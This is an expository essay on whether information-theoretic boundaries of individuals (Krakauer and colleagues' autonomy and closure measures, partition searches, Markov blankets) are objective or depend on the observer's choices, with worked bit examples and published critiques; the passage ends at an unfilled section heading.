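# Are information-based boundaries objective? Observer choice, hidden assumptions and the limits of measurement

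## What the measures compute and what must be chosen first

Information-based theories of individuality try to find the boundaries of an organism, a colony or some other agent by measuring how well a candidate system predicts its own future and how much its surroundings add to the prediction. The mathematics goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on how much information a sender can transmit over a noisy channel. In the biological version, the channel can run through time, with the organism now as the sender and the same organism a moment later as the receiver.

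Visible membranes are a poor guide to individuals. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and a colony may split into groups that do not touch, yet the colony as a whole adapts to changes around it. A virus needs a host cell's protein-making machinery to complete its life cycle, but it keeps an identity distinct from the host's. A human body holds about 37 trillion microbes alongside 30 trillion human cells. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) suspect that a membrane is one way some systems hold themselves together, and that something more general makes them individuals. They want a procedure that a visitor to an exoplanet could run on survey data while knowing almost nothing about the life there. They propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. On this account, individuality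 comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

Researchers disagree about whether a boundary found this way is a fact about the world or partly a product of how someone set up the measurement. Some hold that searching many candidate divisions finds real individuals. Others hold that real boundaries lie in Markov blankets, a kind of statistical screen explained below. Some hold that every boundary is relative to the observer's set-up, while others hold that some variables come out the same for every observer. Still others hold that only interventions, in which an experimenter sets a variable from outside, can establish a boundary.

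### Entropy and shared information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every value x that the variable can take, and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain. Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* uses a practical interpretation of entropy as the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to encode each independent draw of the variable.

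Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains for an observer who already has Y. Mutual information is the amount by which Y brought the uncertainty down:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two records of the same coin toss share 1 bit, and records of two separate tosses share none. Because I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), mutual information alone cannot show which of two processes drives the other.

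Conditional mutual information is what X and Y share for an observer who already has a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) explains it as the extra information about one variable that a second contains and a third does not. Having Z can shrink the shared information. If X and Y are both copies of Z, they share 1 bit for someone who has not seen Z and nothing for someone who has. Less obviously, having Z can create shared information. Let X and Y be separate coin tosses, and let Z record whether they match. X and Y share nothing, but anyone who has Z can work out X from Y, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. A chain rule connects the two kinds of mutual information, and most of what follows rests on it:

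I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

In words, what Y and Z together reveal about X is what Y reveals plus whatever Z adds.

### Adding a direction

To get at direction, an analyst can shift one record in time and compute the mutual information between Y now and X one step later. Schreiber objected in 2000 that the result still mixes two things: information that actually passes from Y to X, and information that both have because of a common history or a common input. His alternative, transfer entropy, takes X's own past into account first. With one step of history it is

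T(Y→X) = I(X′;Y|X) = Σ p(x′,x,y) log₂ [ p(x′|x,y) / p(x′|x) ]

where the prime marks the state one time step later. If Y makes no difference to the odds of X's next state for someone who has X's present state, the ratio in the brackets is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the transfer entropy. Longer histories go into the formula in the same way, in place of the single present states.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on chains of 100 simulated units in which each unit influenced only the next. In one chain, at a coupling strength of about 0.18, the units settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. No information was moving and the transfer entropy was correctly zero, but neighbouring units had a lagged mutual information of 1 bit, which wrongly suggested a flow. In another type of chain, with each unit's state reduced to one binary digit, the mutual information between neighbours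 was zero even though information was flowing, and the transfer entropy in the direction of the coupling was positive.

Granger causality, which comes from econometrics, applies the same idea to prediction error. The analyst fits two regressions for X, one on X's past alone and one on X's past together with Y's. If ε is the error left over without Y and ε′ the error left over with it, then

F(Y→X) = ln [ var(ε) / var(ε′) ]

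A value of zero means that Y's past did not help. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that F is exactly twice the transfer entropy when all the variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and both quantities use natural logarithms. In bits, the transfer entropy is then ½ log₂ [ var(ε) / var(ε′) ], the form used in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026). If adding Y's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is half a bit. The equality can fail outside the Gaussian case, so *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) treats transfer entropy as a nonlinear version of Granger causality. Barnett and colleagues caution that a Granger-causal link is a finding about prediction and need not match a physical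 cause.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. For an observer who has the blanket's state, the inside carries no further information about the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Requiring the inside and outside to be independent given the blanket is the same as requiring I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) calls the blanket states an "informational boundary" for this reason. In this form the condition concerns states at a single moment, whereas transfer entropy relates the present to the next step.

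The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables joined by arrows of influence. In such a network, the blanket of a set of variables consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (those it influences) and the other parents of its children. Strictly, any set that screens the variables off from the rest of the network is a blanket, and the smallest such set is a Markov boundary, though *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. Later work on the free energy principle, a theory of how systems persist by keeping to a limited range of states, used blankets to explain where things end. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) splits the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards.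 In a heating system, the room temperature would count as external, the thermometer as sensory, the controller as internal and the heater as active. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, set out the dispute over whether this makes the blanket a real feature of the world or leaves it a modelling tool.

### The system and its environment

Krakauer and colleagues build their measures on a simple model. The system S has a finite set of possible states, and so does the environment E. A transition rule φ(e,s;s′) gives the probability that the system moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the environment is in state e. A matching rule ψ(s,e;e′) does the same for the environment, and a starting distribution μ(s,e) gives the probability of each opening pair of states. To run the model, one draws a pair from μ, uses φ to draw the system's next state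 and ψ to draw the environment's, and repeats. The probability of a whole history is the product of the steps:

μ(s₁,e₁) × φ(e₁,s₁;s₂) × ψ(s₁,e₁;e₂) × φ(e₂,s₂;s₃) × ψ(s₂,e₂;e₃) × …

Everything else is a matter of applying the quantities above to one step of this process. Three of them do most of the work:

A* = I(S′;S)

A = I(S′;S|E)

nC = I(S′;E|S)

A* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. A measures how much the system's present state adds to that prediction for an observer who already knows the environment's state. nC, short for non-closure, measures how much the environment's state adds for an observer who already knows the system's state, and it has the same form as a one-step transfer entropy from environment to system. Krakauer and colleagues associate a high A* with "organismal" individuality and a high A with "colonial" individuality, which they expect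 in microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings. They associate nC with structures that the environment drives, such as vortices in a fluid with a temperature gradient.

The three are not independent. Take the total, I(S′;S,E), which is everything that system and environment together reveal about the system's next state. The chain rule splits it in two ways, depending on which of the two goes first:

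I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) = A* + nC

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E) = I(S′;E) + A

Both lines add up to the same total, so

A* + nC = A + I(S′;E)

an equation that Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the paper, wrote out in full. It is a piece of bookkeeping, true of any system whatever, and it exposes a decision about credit. Where system and environment carry the same information about what comes next, A* credits the system with it and A credits the environment.

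Which assignment is right depends on how the system and its environment influence each other. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed both measures in *Autonomy* (2008). They recommended A, which conditions on the environment, when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act in combination. They recommended A* when the system has full control over its environment. They found that when each influences the other, the observed correlations do not settle whether the system or the environment produced them.

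### Copying, XOR and a driven system

Two small cases show how the measures behave. Let S and E be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Suppose first that the system copies itself, so that S′ = S. The present state removes all uncertainty about the next one, so A* = 1 bit. Knowing E doesn't change this, so A = 1 bit as well. The environment adds no information, so nC = 0, and this is as clear a case of an individual as the framework offers.

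Now let S′ = S XOR E, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and let the environment produce a fresh random bit at every step. If S is 0, the next state equals E; if S is 1, it is the opposite of E. Either way, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the system's present state predicts nothing on its own and A* = 0. But for an observer who knows E, S determines the next state, so A = 1. Likewise, E determines it for an observer who knows S, so nC = 1. The system therefore has no individuality by A* and maximal individuality by A. A and nC also measure the same bit, A as the system's autonomy and nC as the environment's influence, and neither value alone is much reason to draw a boundary around S.

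In a third case, the environment drives the system. The environment's bit never changes, and the system copies it at every step (S′ = E). If the two bits start out independent, the system's state at first predicts nothing about its next state, and nC = 1. After one step the bits match. From then on, the system's present state predicts its next one perfectly, with A* = 1 and nC = 0, although the transition rule still depends on the environment alone.

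| Case | A* | A | nC | I(S′;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: S′ = S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR: S′ = S XOR E, fresh E each step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Driven, first step: S′ = E, S and E independent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driven, later steps: S′ = E, S and E equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, A* + nC equals A + I(S′;E). The last row illustrates informational closure, the term theorists use when nC is zero. Krakauer and colleagues note that a closed system need not be causally independent of its environment. An observer only has to be able to predict the environment's influence from the system's own state.

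They saw the same pattern in a less tidy simulation. The system and environment each had two states, +1 and −1, and three parameters set how the system's next state depended on its own present state (α), on the environment's (β) and on the product of the two (γ). When α is large and the others are zero, the system nearly always copies its own present state. When γ is large and the others are zero, the rule is almost exactly XOR with the states relabelled. At γ = 5, the next state equals the product of the two present states with a probability of about 0.99995. As γ grew, A and A* diverged, with A clearest where α and β were low and A* remaining only where α was high. When the team gave the environment a memory and coupled the system strongly to the environment, with γ low, A* was high while A and nC were low, as in the last row of the table.

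Dividing the total into four parts explains the disagreements. The parts are information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, information that both carry (shared), and information that appears only when an observer has both (complementary, or synergistic). Both A* and A include the system's unique part, but A* adds the shared part and A adds the complementary part. The copying system's bit is entirely unique, the XOR bit is entirely complementary, and the bit in the later steps of the driven case is entirely shared. The ordinary measures determine all four parts in these extreme cases, but not in general, because they supply only three independent equations for four unknowns. Someone therefore has to define one of the parts separately, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among the published proposals "remains disputed".

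### Four choices before the first number

The toy cases came with their bits, boundary, clock and probabilities specified, but for a real ant colony or cell, an observer must choose all four before applying any of these formulas.

1. The variables: what to record, and how finely. In the XOR case an observer who records only S sees a string of random bits, finds A* = 0, and has no means of computing A or nC.

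2. The partition: which variables belong to the system and which to the environment. Move the XOR environment inside the system, so that the system is now the pair (S,E), and A* rises from 0 to 1 bit with no change in the world. *Autonomy* already spoke of the "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment that it had taken for granted.

3. The time step. Take the simulated unit of Krakauer and colleagues with α = 2 and the other parameters at zero, a copier that makes an error about once in 55 steps. Over one step A* is about 0.87 bits, over ten steps 0.38, and over a hundred less than 0.001.

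4. The probability model: the starting distribution, how much of the past counts, and whether the variables follow a Gaussian or some other form. In the driven case a single transition rule gave nC = 1 or nC = 0, depending only on whether the two bits began independent or equal.

Together the four make up the observer's frame. How finely the data are recorded can matter a good deal on its own. Schreiber showed that when a continuous quantity is divided into boxes, the entropy generally grows without limit as the boxes shrink. Transfer entropy settles to a finite value, unless one process determines the other exactly, in which case it also grows without limit.

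Researchers who build such measures acknowledge much of this. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. Their results depend on the division into system and environment, the timescale and the initial distribution, which they describe as generally "subjective" choices of the scientist. Their example timescales are a year for rocks and an hour for hurricanes. For human beings they would accept anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years, a range of more than ten orders of magnitude. They add that one could instead choose the settings that maximize the measured information. Krakauer and colleagues likewise grant that an observer can know few of these settings in advance, and they warn that the regularities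 are unlikely to appear over very short or very long timescales. They expect the search for individuals to support some settings over others, but the paper leaves the algorithm to future work.

Even with a complete frame, an observer must still estimate the probabilities in the formulas from a finite record. If the observer assumes the data are Gaussian, the covariances are enough. Otherwise, Barnett and colleagues point out, the answer varies with the estimation technique, and the simplest one, which sorts the data into boxes and counts, often fails to converge on the right value. Schreiber analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Over a wide range of resolutions, his estimates showed more information passing from heart to breath than the other way, but at the finest resolutions both estimates fell towards zero because too few data points remained to compare.

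## The view that a search over partitions finds real individuals

Krakauer and colleagues build their theory on the idea that an observer who must choose a partition before measuring anything can try many and see which ones work. The first division into system and environment can be arbitrary. The observer computes the measures for it, does the same for other divisions, and keeps those in which the system carries enough information into its own future. The observer checks only afterwards whether the resulting systems include the cells, organisms and populations that biologists already recognise.

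The procedure is meant to address the doubt that ant colonies and viruses might be individuals in name only, because people are biased towards seeing certain kinds of aggregate. If a search of measurements alone found the colony, that would be some evidence that the boundary does not come from how people look at ants. The team compare their approach to recent particle physics, where researchers look for anomalies in the data without assuming how an undiscovered particle behaves. They also compare the measures to filters, since infrared reveals patterns that visible light does not. The filter comparison is probably the best argument for the view. A boundary may show up only with a suitable choice of variables and time step and still be a fact about the world, just as a warm object is warm whether or not anyone has an infrared camera. Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* (2020) presented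 the work to general readers as part of a search for an "objective definition" of life's basic units.

Because individuals come in degrees and can be nested, two observers who find different boundaries need not disagree. One may have found a cell and the other the body that contains it. The Santa Fe Institute, where several of the team have worked, lists whirlpools, coral reefs, spider webs and organisms as examples of individuals. This flexibility also makes the theory harder to refute. The team expect the search to find unfamiliar individuals, including societies, so a strange result doesn't count against it.

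### What changed between 2014 and 2020

In 2014 Krakauer and colleagues went further and set out to extract boundaries "through an algorithmic decomposition". They wrote that legitimate partitions would carry information forward while spurious ones would not. Their model was Alan Turing, who replaced competing definitions of computation with a machine that follows a procedure. By 2020 they said they were offering different informational "windows" on individuality, and that finding the optimal partition was not their objective.

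In 2014 they took a high nC as a sign that the observer had picked the wrong unit and was looking at a collection of poorly integrated parts, but in 2020 they took it as the mark of a third form of individual, the environmentally determined kind. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, rejects nC as a measure of individuality because it describes a relation between environment and system, whereas the theory defines an individual by the system's relation to its own future.

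The treatment of colonies changed too. The 2014 paper assigned them to the difference A* − A, which the team expected to be high when a community and its environment act in synergy. But XOR, their standard example of synergy, gives A* − A = −1. The 2020 version assigns colonies to A, which rises with synergy, so the revision looks like an improvement. The formulas for A*, A and nC are the same in both versions, but the team changed the criterion for calling something an individual, which they had to supply themselves.

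### Growing the boundary

Both versions describe the same way to look for a boundary. The observer starts with a small system S, moves a variable D from the environment into it, and recomputes the scores. If R is what remains of the environment, then

new A* = A* + I(D′;S|S′) + I(S′,D′;D|S)

new A = A + I(S′,D′;D|R) + I(D′;S|R,D,S′)

new nC = nC − I(S′;D|S) + I(D′;R|S,D,S′)

In the line for A*, the first added term is the information the old system provides about D's next state beyond what S′ provides. The second is the information D adds about the enlarged system's next state. In the line for nC, the subtracted term is the flow from D into S, which is now internal. The added term is the flow from the rest of the environment into D, which was not counted while D was outside the system. So nC falls only if the flow from D into S is larger than the flow from the rest of the environment into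 D.

If the score does not rise, the observer has included D needlessly. If individuality rises and nC falls, the team sees grounds for thinking that D belongs. In an example with four independent random bits, X and Y swap values at every step (X′ = Y and Y′ = X), while Z and W each keep their own value.

| System | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X, Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X, Y, Z | 3 | 3 | 0 |

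Adding Y works as intended. X's current state predicts nothing about its next state, but the pair's current state fully predicts the pair's next state without outside information. Adding Z then raises A* by another bit because Z predicts its own next state, even though it has no connection with X or Y. An observer who also requires nC to fall would sensibly stop at the pair.

Requiring both a rise in A* and a fall in nC can stop the search too early. Suppose three bits pass their values around a ring (X′ = Y, Y′ = Z, Z′ = X). If the observer starts from X, adding either Y or Z raises A* from 0 to 1 bit but leaves nC at 1, so the observer stops. Adding both would have raised A* to 3 bits and cut nC to 0.

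An observer can avoid this trap by trying every possible system. Each of n variables can go to the system or to the environment, which makes 2ⁿ assignments. Two of those leave one side empty, so 2ⁿ − 2 remain, a count that Bourrat also gave in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. Twenty variables allow 1,048,574 assignments, and a hundred allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Bourrat points out that this counts every division twice, with the labels swapped, but halving the numbers hardly helps. For anything like a real organism, the observer needs a shortcut, which may affect which boundaries the observer finds.

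### A score that never falls

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that A* and A can only grow or stay level as the system expands, because every term added to them in the equations above is zero or positive. They reported this in 2014 without a remedy. In 2020 they added that the measures "are not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals" and that a precise boundary would require a penalty on size. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, faces a similar problem when defining individuals in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. Without some constraint, he writes, the whole configuration "would trivially be one individual".

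Suppose three variables carry 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 bits about their own next states. If they are independent, their contributions to A* add up, so the system with all three has the highest score, 1.5 bits. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per variable, the third contributes less than its penalty, so the best system contains only the first two and has a net score of 0.8 bits. With a penalty of 0.05 bits, the best system contains all three and has a net score of 1.35 bits. With a penalty of 0.6 bits, it contains only the first.

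The three variables give no reason to prefer one penalty over another, and the 2020 paper gives neither a value nor a way to find one. It says that individuals maximise their prediction of the future "while minimizing their coding capacity", which suggests that the penalty could reflect the resources an organism uses for memory. But the observer would then need to know which organism was using them before running the search that was supposed to identify it.

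A penalty on size also fails to exclude groups of unrelated variables. With a penalty of 0.3 bits, the procedure returns an "individual" made of two variables that never interact. Averaging the score over the variables works better. The average is 0.9 bits for the first variable alone, 0.7 for the first two and 0.5 for all three, so grouping unrelated variables no longer raises the score. Bourrat similarly proposes dividing the score by the entropy of the system's state when comparing levels. He acknowledges that a system with very few possible states can then score as well as a complex one, and suggests excluding such systems by setting a minimum entropy "to be determined by the observer".

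He also points out that the measures, even in his causal revision, cannot distinguish a whole organism from one of its tissues or from half an organism. As a tentative fix, he proposes counting only the coarsest description at which the score reaches its maximum, but he leaves the details to future work.

An observer could also report the range of charges over which each boundary is best, instead of choosing one charge. Doubrovinski does this with the thresholds in his own theory, grading a split between individuals by the range over which it persists. In the example, the system with all three variables is best for charges up to 0.1 bits, the system with two from 0.1 to 0.5, and the first variable alone from 0.5 to 0.9. The last two ranges tie for widest. Reporting the ranges seems more honest than giving a single figure, but it doesn't produce a single boundary.

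### Can the search justify its own settings?

Krakauer and colleagues answer the complaint that the observer chose the variables and the time step by saying that each "will obtain relative support" from the search itself. The same passage appears in the 2014 version. On a natural reading, the observer repeats the search under many settings and trusts those that reveal clear individuals, much as someone focusing a microscope trusts the position where the edges are sharp.

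Comparing scores from different settings requires a common scale. For a system that copies itself perfectly, A* is 1 bit if the observer records two equally likely states and 2 bits if the observer records four. Raw scores would therefore favor the finer recording for any system of this kind, while dividing by entropy gives 1 in both cases and favors neither. The observer also chooses the scoring rule, and which settings gain support depends on that choice.

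A boundary that stayed in the same place across many reasonable settings would be better evidence, but neither version of the theory reports such a test. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, which compares measures on simulated agents, gives some reason to doubt that a boundary would pass. Information measures calculated from an agent's observed activity depend on the tasks it was performing at the time, so the paper describes their values as "not intrinsic properties of the agent itself".

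In a provisional comparison of several theories of individuality, Doubrovinski judges that the measures of Krakauer and colleagues do not change when states are relabelled but do depend on the choice of variables. He also notes that their candidate individuals are fixed sets of variables, compared from one step to the next. This matters for living things because they move and replace their material. For example, if the variables record what is happening at each place in a dish, the boundary drawn around a cell stays where it is when the cell swims away.

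### Telling one kind of individual from another

The simulation in the 2020 paper addresses a narrower question. It has two units, and the team decided beforehand which was the system, so there was no boundary to find. They wanted to see which kind of individuality the measures would register. The system's next state follows the rule

p(s′|s,e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse)])

where δ is a constant bias and, as before, α, β and γ weight the system's own state, the environment's state and their product. Krakauer and colleagues varied all three, first with a random environment and then with one that repeated its own state about 98% of the time. In neither case did the system influence the environment.

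Putting numbers into the rule shows how the two kinds come apart. With a random environment, α = 2 and β = δ = 0, the values in bits are:

| γ | A* (organismal) | A (colonial) | nC (environmental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0 the environment has no effect, and the organismal and colonial scores are the same. At γ = 2 the system nearly always copies itself when the environment is at +1, and moves at random when the environment is at −1. An observer who can see the environment knows when the system's present state is informative, so A is higher than A*. At γ = 5 the rule is almost exactly XOR. A and nC are equal, so the scores alone cannot distinguish a colony from a system driven by the environment. The lasting environment gave the driven pattern described earlier when it was strongly coupled to the system.

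The team explain these patterns with partial information decomposition, the four-part division introduced earlier. A* and A both contain the information unique to the system. nC and I(S′;E) both contain the information unique to the environment, but nC also includes the synergistic part, while I(S′;E) includes the shared part. The team interpret the shared part as what the system has acquired by adapting to its surroundings, the unique parts as memory held only in the system or only in the environment, and the synergistic part as regulation, which requires both together. Because the ordinary measures do not fully determine the decomposition, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, take the shared part to be the smaller of I(S′;S) and I(S′;E), and they note that other definitions give different values.

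The definition is disputed because it can count independent information as shared. For example, a system might have two slots, each holding one bit. At every step, it keeps the bit in the first slot and writes a fresh random bit from the environment into the second. The system and the environment each provide 1 bit of information about the next state, so the minimum rule sets the shared part at 1 bit, even though the two bits are independent and concern different slots. Someone who thinks that sharing requires common content would set it at zero.

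| Part or measure | Minimum rule | Common content required |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 0 |
| Unique to the system | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to the environment | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 |
| A* | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| nC | 1 | 1 |

All four parts change, but A*, A and nC keep their values because their formulas do not include the parts. A search that uses only these three measures would return the same boundary under either definition. The disagreement affects the explanation of the result, such as whether an organism's A* comes from adaptation or private memory.

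### What the procedure has found so far

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) looked for individuals larger than a species in the Tangled Nature model, a simulated ecosystem. It has 1,024 possible species, and how well each reproduces depends on which others are present. For each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. They computed the organismal score, A*, for 10,000 combinations of species at each group size and normalised it by group size.

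At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest scores. At 0.04 the highest-scoring size was three species, and at 0.042 and 0.045 it was one. From about 0.05, no stable populations formed. When the team ran a version in which all species interacted with equal strength, they found no organisation beyond pairs. This is good evidence that the normalised score depends on how species interact and doesn't simply rise with group size.

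The result is an average for each group size, though, so it does not identify any particular six species as an individual. The researchers also estimated probabilities by comparing the same generation across thousands of runs, which field ecologists cannot do because a real ecosystem has only one history. Rajpal and colleagues say that applying the methods to real-world datasets needs more work.

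Ikegami and colleagues used real data from the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena thermophila*. They filmed seven small communities as each grew from one cell to eight, tracking 105 cells at ten frames a second. They treated one cell's kinetic energy as the system and the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as the environment. Midway through the cells' lives, a cell's own state carried an average of 0.94 bits about its next state, compared with 0.05 bits from the other cells. The cell does well as an individual by this standard, but the speed of almost any moving object resembles its speed a moment earlier. The tracking software had also set the boundary of each cell before any information was measured.

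The study also shows how differently the same formula can be interpreted. Krakauer and colleagues read a large A* − A as a sign of non-trivial closure, meaning that a system has information about its environment and needs little more from it. Ikegami and colleagues call a cell "information-closed" when A* − A is close to zero while the cell's energy still correlates with that of its neighbours, a definition they acknowledge departs from the classical one. By their count, 1% of cells were closed early in life, 27% in the middle and 13% at the end. The cells they call "coupled", 97% of the total early on, have the clearly positive values that Krakauer and colleagues associate with closure.

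*Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) suggests that the individuality measures could supply candidate partitions for research on heredity. Neither the ecosystem study nor the *Tetrahymena* study tests whether the measures can recover known individuals from data with no boundaries marked. The *Tetrahymena* films would make a fair test. The search would have to pick out the cells from the brightness of each pixel alone, and the pixels each cell occupies would change as it swims.

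## The view that Markov blankets are real boundaries

The search over partitions needs a penalty on size because its scores never fall as the system grows. A Markov blanket seems to need no penalty, since a set of variables either screens off the inside from the outside or doesn't. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use this condition to define a thing. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) starts with a system at steady state, where the probability of each possible state no longer changes. A thing within this system consists of internal states and a blanket. The internal and external states at any moment are independent once the blanket's state at that moment is known.

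Later versions of the theory apply this condition to whole histories. External states influence the blanket's sensory states but not its active states, while internal states influence the active states but not the sensory ones. A drawing of a bacterium illustrates the theory, with the cell membrane as the sensory states and protein filaments beneath it as the active states.

If this view is right, an observer finds a boundary rather than choosing it. Some supporters have said so. In 2018 Allen and Friston wrote that a system's "very existence" depends on conserving its Markov blanket. In 2019 Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", meaning about what exists. Bruineberg and colleagues quote both passages as examples of a confusion.

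### A tool or a feature of the world

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a statistical model and show which variables its user can safely ignore, from "Friston blankets", the supposed physical boundaries. In their view, confusing the two is like taking the contour lines on a map for part of the landscape. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound but does not by itself establish that Friston blankets exist.

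Bruineberg and colleagues trace the view that Markov blankets are real boundaries to a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" gathered into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected as the internal states. He then assigned their parents, children and children's other parents to the blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles were densely packed and their forces were short-range. The result also depended on choosing eight internal particles, ignoring Newtonian forces, and setting a threshold for counting two particles as connected.

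Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and they fire either when a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or when the patient's brain sends a motor command. If the motor command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent, so the hammer belongs to the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons are made internal too, the blanket still contains the hammer, and also anyone who moves the leg by kicking it.

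Friston and colleagues give a partial answer by saying that the rule about parents and children cannot be applied directly to influences that unfold over time, but the 2013 simulation relied on that rule. The example also raises a problem that no change of rule would solve. A more detailed model would put the tendon and a sensory nerve between the hammer and the spinal cord, so the nerve would replace the hammer in the blanket, and a still more detailed model would move the blanket again. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a blanket's location depends partly on how the modeller describes the system.

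Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the two kinds are the same mathematical object in different settings. He compares them to the number 1, which is separated from 2 by no other whole numbers but by infinitely many real numbers. More importantly, he denies that the free energy principle is metaphysics. He favours instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions, and says that blankets provide models of boundaries which researchers can test and improve. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives up the claim that blankets are objective boundaries, because a useful fiction may fit one purpose better than another without showing where an organism ends.

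The commentary *There is no “inference within a model”* rejects the instrumentalist position as a research programme and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind lies entirely inside the organism.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reject the literal reading because a model is always a model, but they see a continuum between using a blanket as a tool and describing something real. A biologist might begin with a blanket as a convenient way to divide up the data, then add the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane, making increasingly specific claims about the mechanisms at work. Seth and his colleagues think the blanket still contributes by specifying the part of the model that deals with the boundary. That seems right, but the evidence about membranes would then provide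 most of the reason to believe in the cell's boundary.

### Two definitions that come apart

Even supporters who treat blankets as real have not always meant the same thing by "blanket". In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) distinguish two conditions in Friston's publications. The first is that internal and external states do not directly influence each other, and each part of the blanket responds to only one side. The second is the statistical condition above. They prove that neither condition implies the other by constructing one system that satisfies only the first and another that satisfies only the second.

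Simple systems of bits show how this can happen, and why it matters whether the condition applies to a single moment or to a history. In the table below, a "fresh" bit is set by a new coin toss at every step. The last two columns give the information that the inside and outside share for an observer who knows the blanket's state.

| Rule | Direct influence between inside and outside? | Shared at one moment (bits) | Shared over whole histories (bits per step) |
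|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket fresh; inside and outside both copy its last bit | No | 1 | 0 |
| Blanket and outside fresh; inside copies the outside's last bit | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Inside and outside fresh; blanket records whether their last bits matched | No | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the inside and outside always match because both copied a bit that the blanket no longer holds. The blanket's history fully explains this match, although its present state doesn't help explain it. In the second row, the outside controls the inside, but a snapshot doesn't show this because the outside has already changed.

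Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) therefore recommend, in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, conditioning on the history of the sensory and active states. They argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given those states at one moment, but that it holds given their history under mild assumptions. Jeff Beck and Ramstead also use histories in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They derive independence from separate sources of noise and the absence of direct interaction between inside and outside. The third row meets both requirements, but independence still fails because its single blanket bit responds to both sides at once. Independence therefore also requires the division into sensory and active states, which Beck and Ramstead's equations leave out.

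Friston and colleagues answered an earlier version of the critique. They agreed that the two conditions are generally different and that early accounts had not stated the requirements explicitly. But they said that the free energy principle applies only where both conditions hold, and they described the definition of a thing as made "stipulatively". This reply makes the principle consistent, but only by making it conditional. A system without a blanket is no longer a counterexample because it falls outside the theory, but researchers must still find out whether the theory covers cells and animals.

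Some versions of the theory add an assumption to make the two conditions fit together, and Biehl and colleagues found a further difficulty with it. The assumption turns the system into a chain in which external states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. Sensory states then have no direct effect on internal states, and active states have none on external states, so the names "sensory" and "active" seem misplaced. Friston and colleagues accept the chain as a special case that may be common where influences are short-range, as in their bacterium example. They also give a more general form that restores the missing direct effects.

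### Does sparse coupling produce a blanket?

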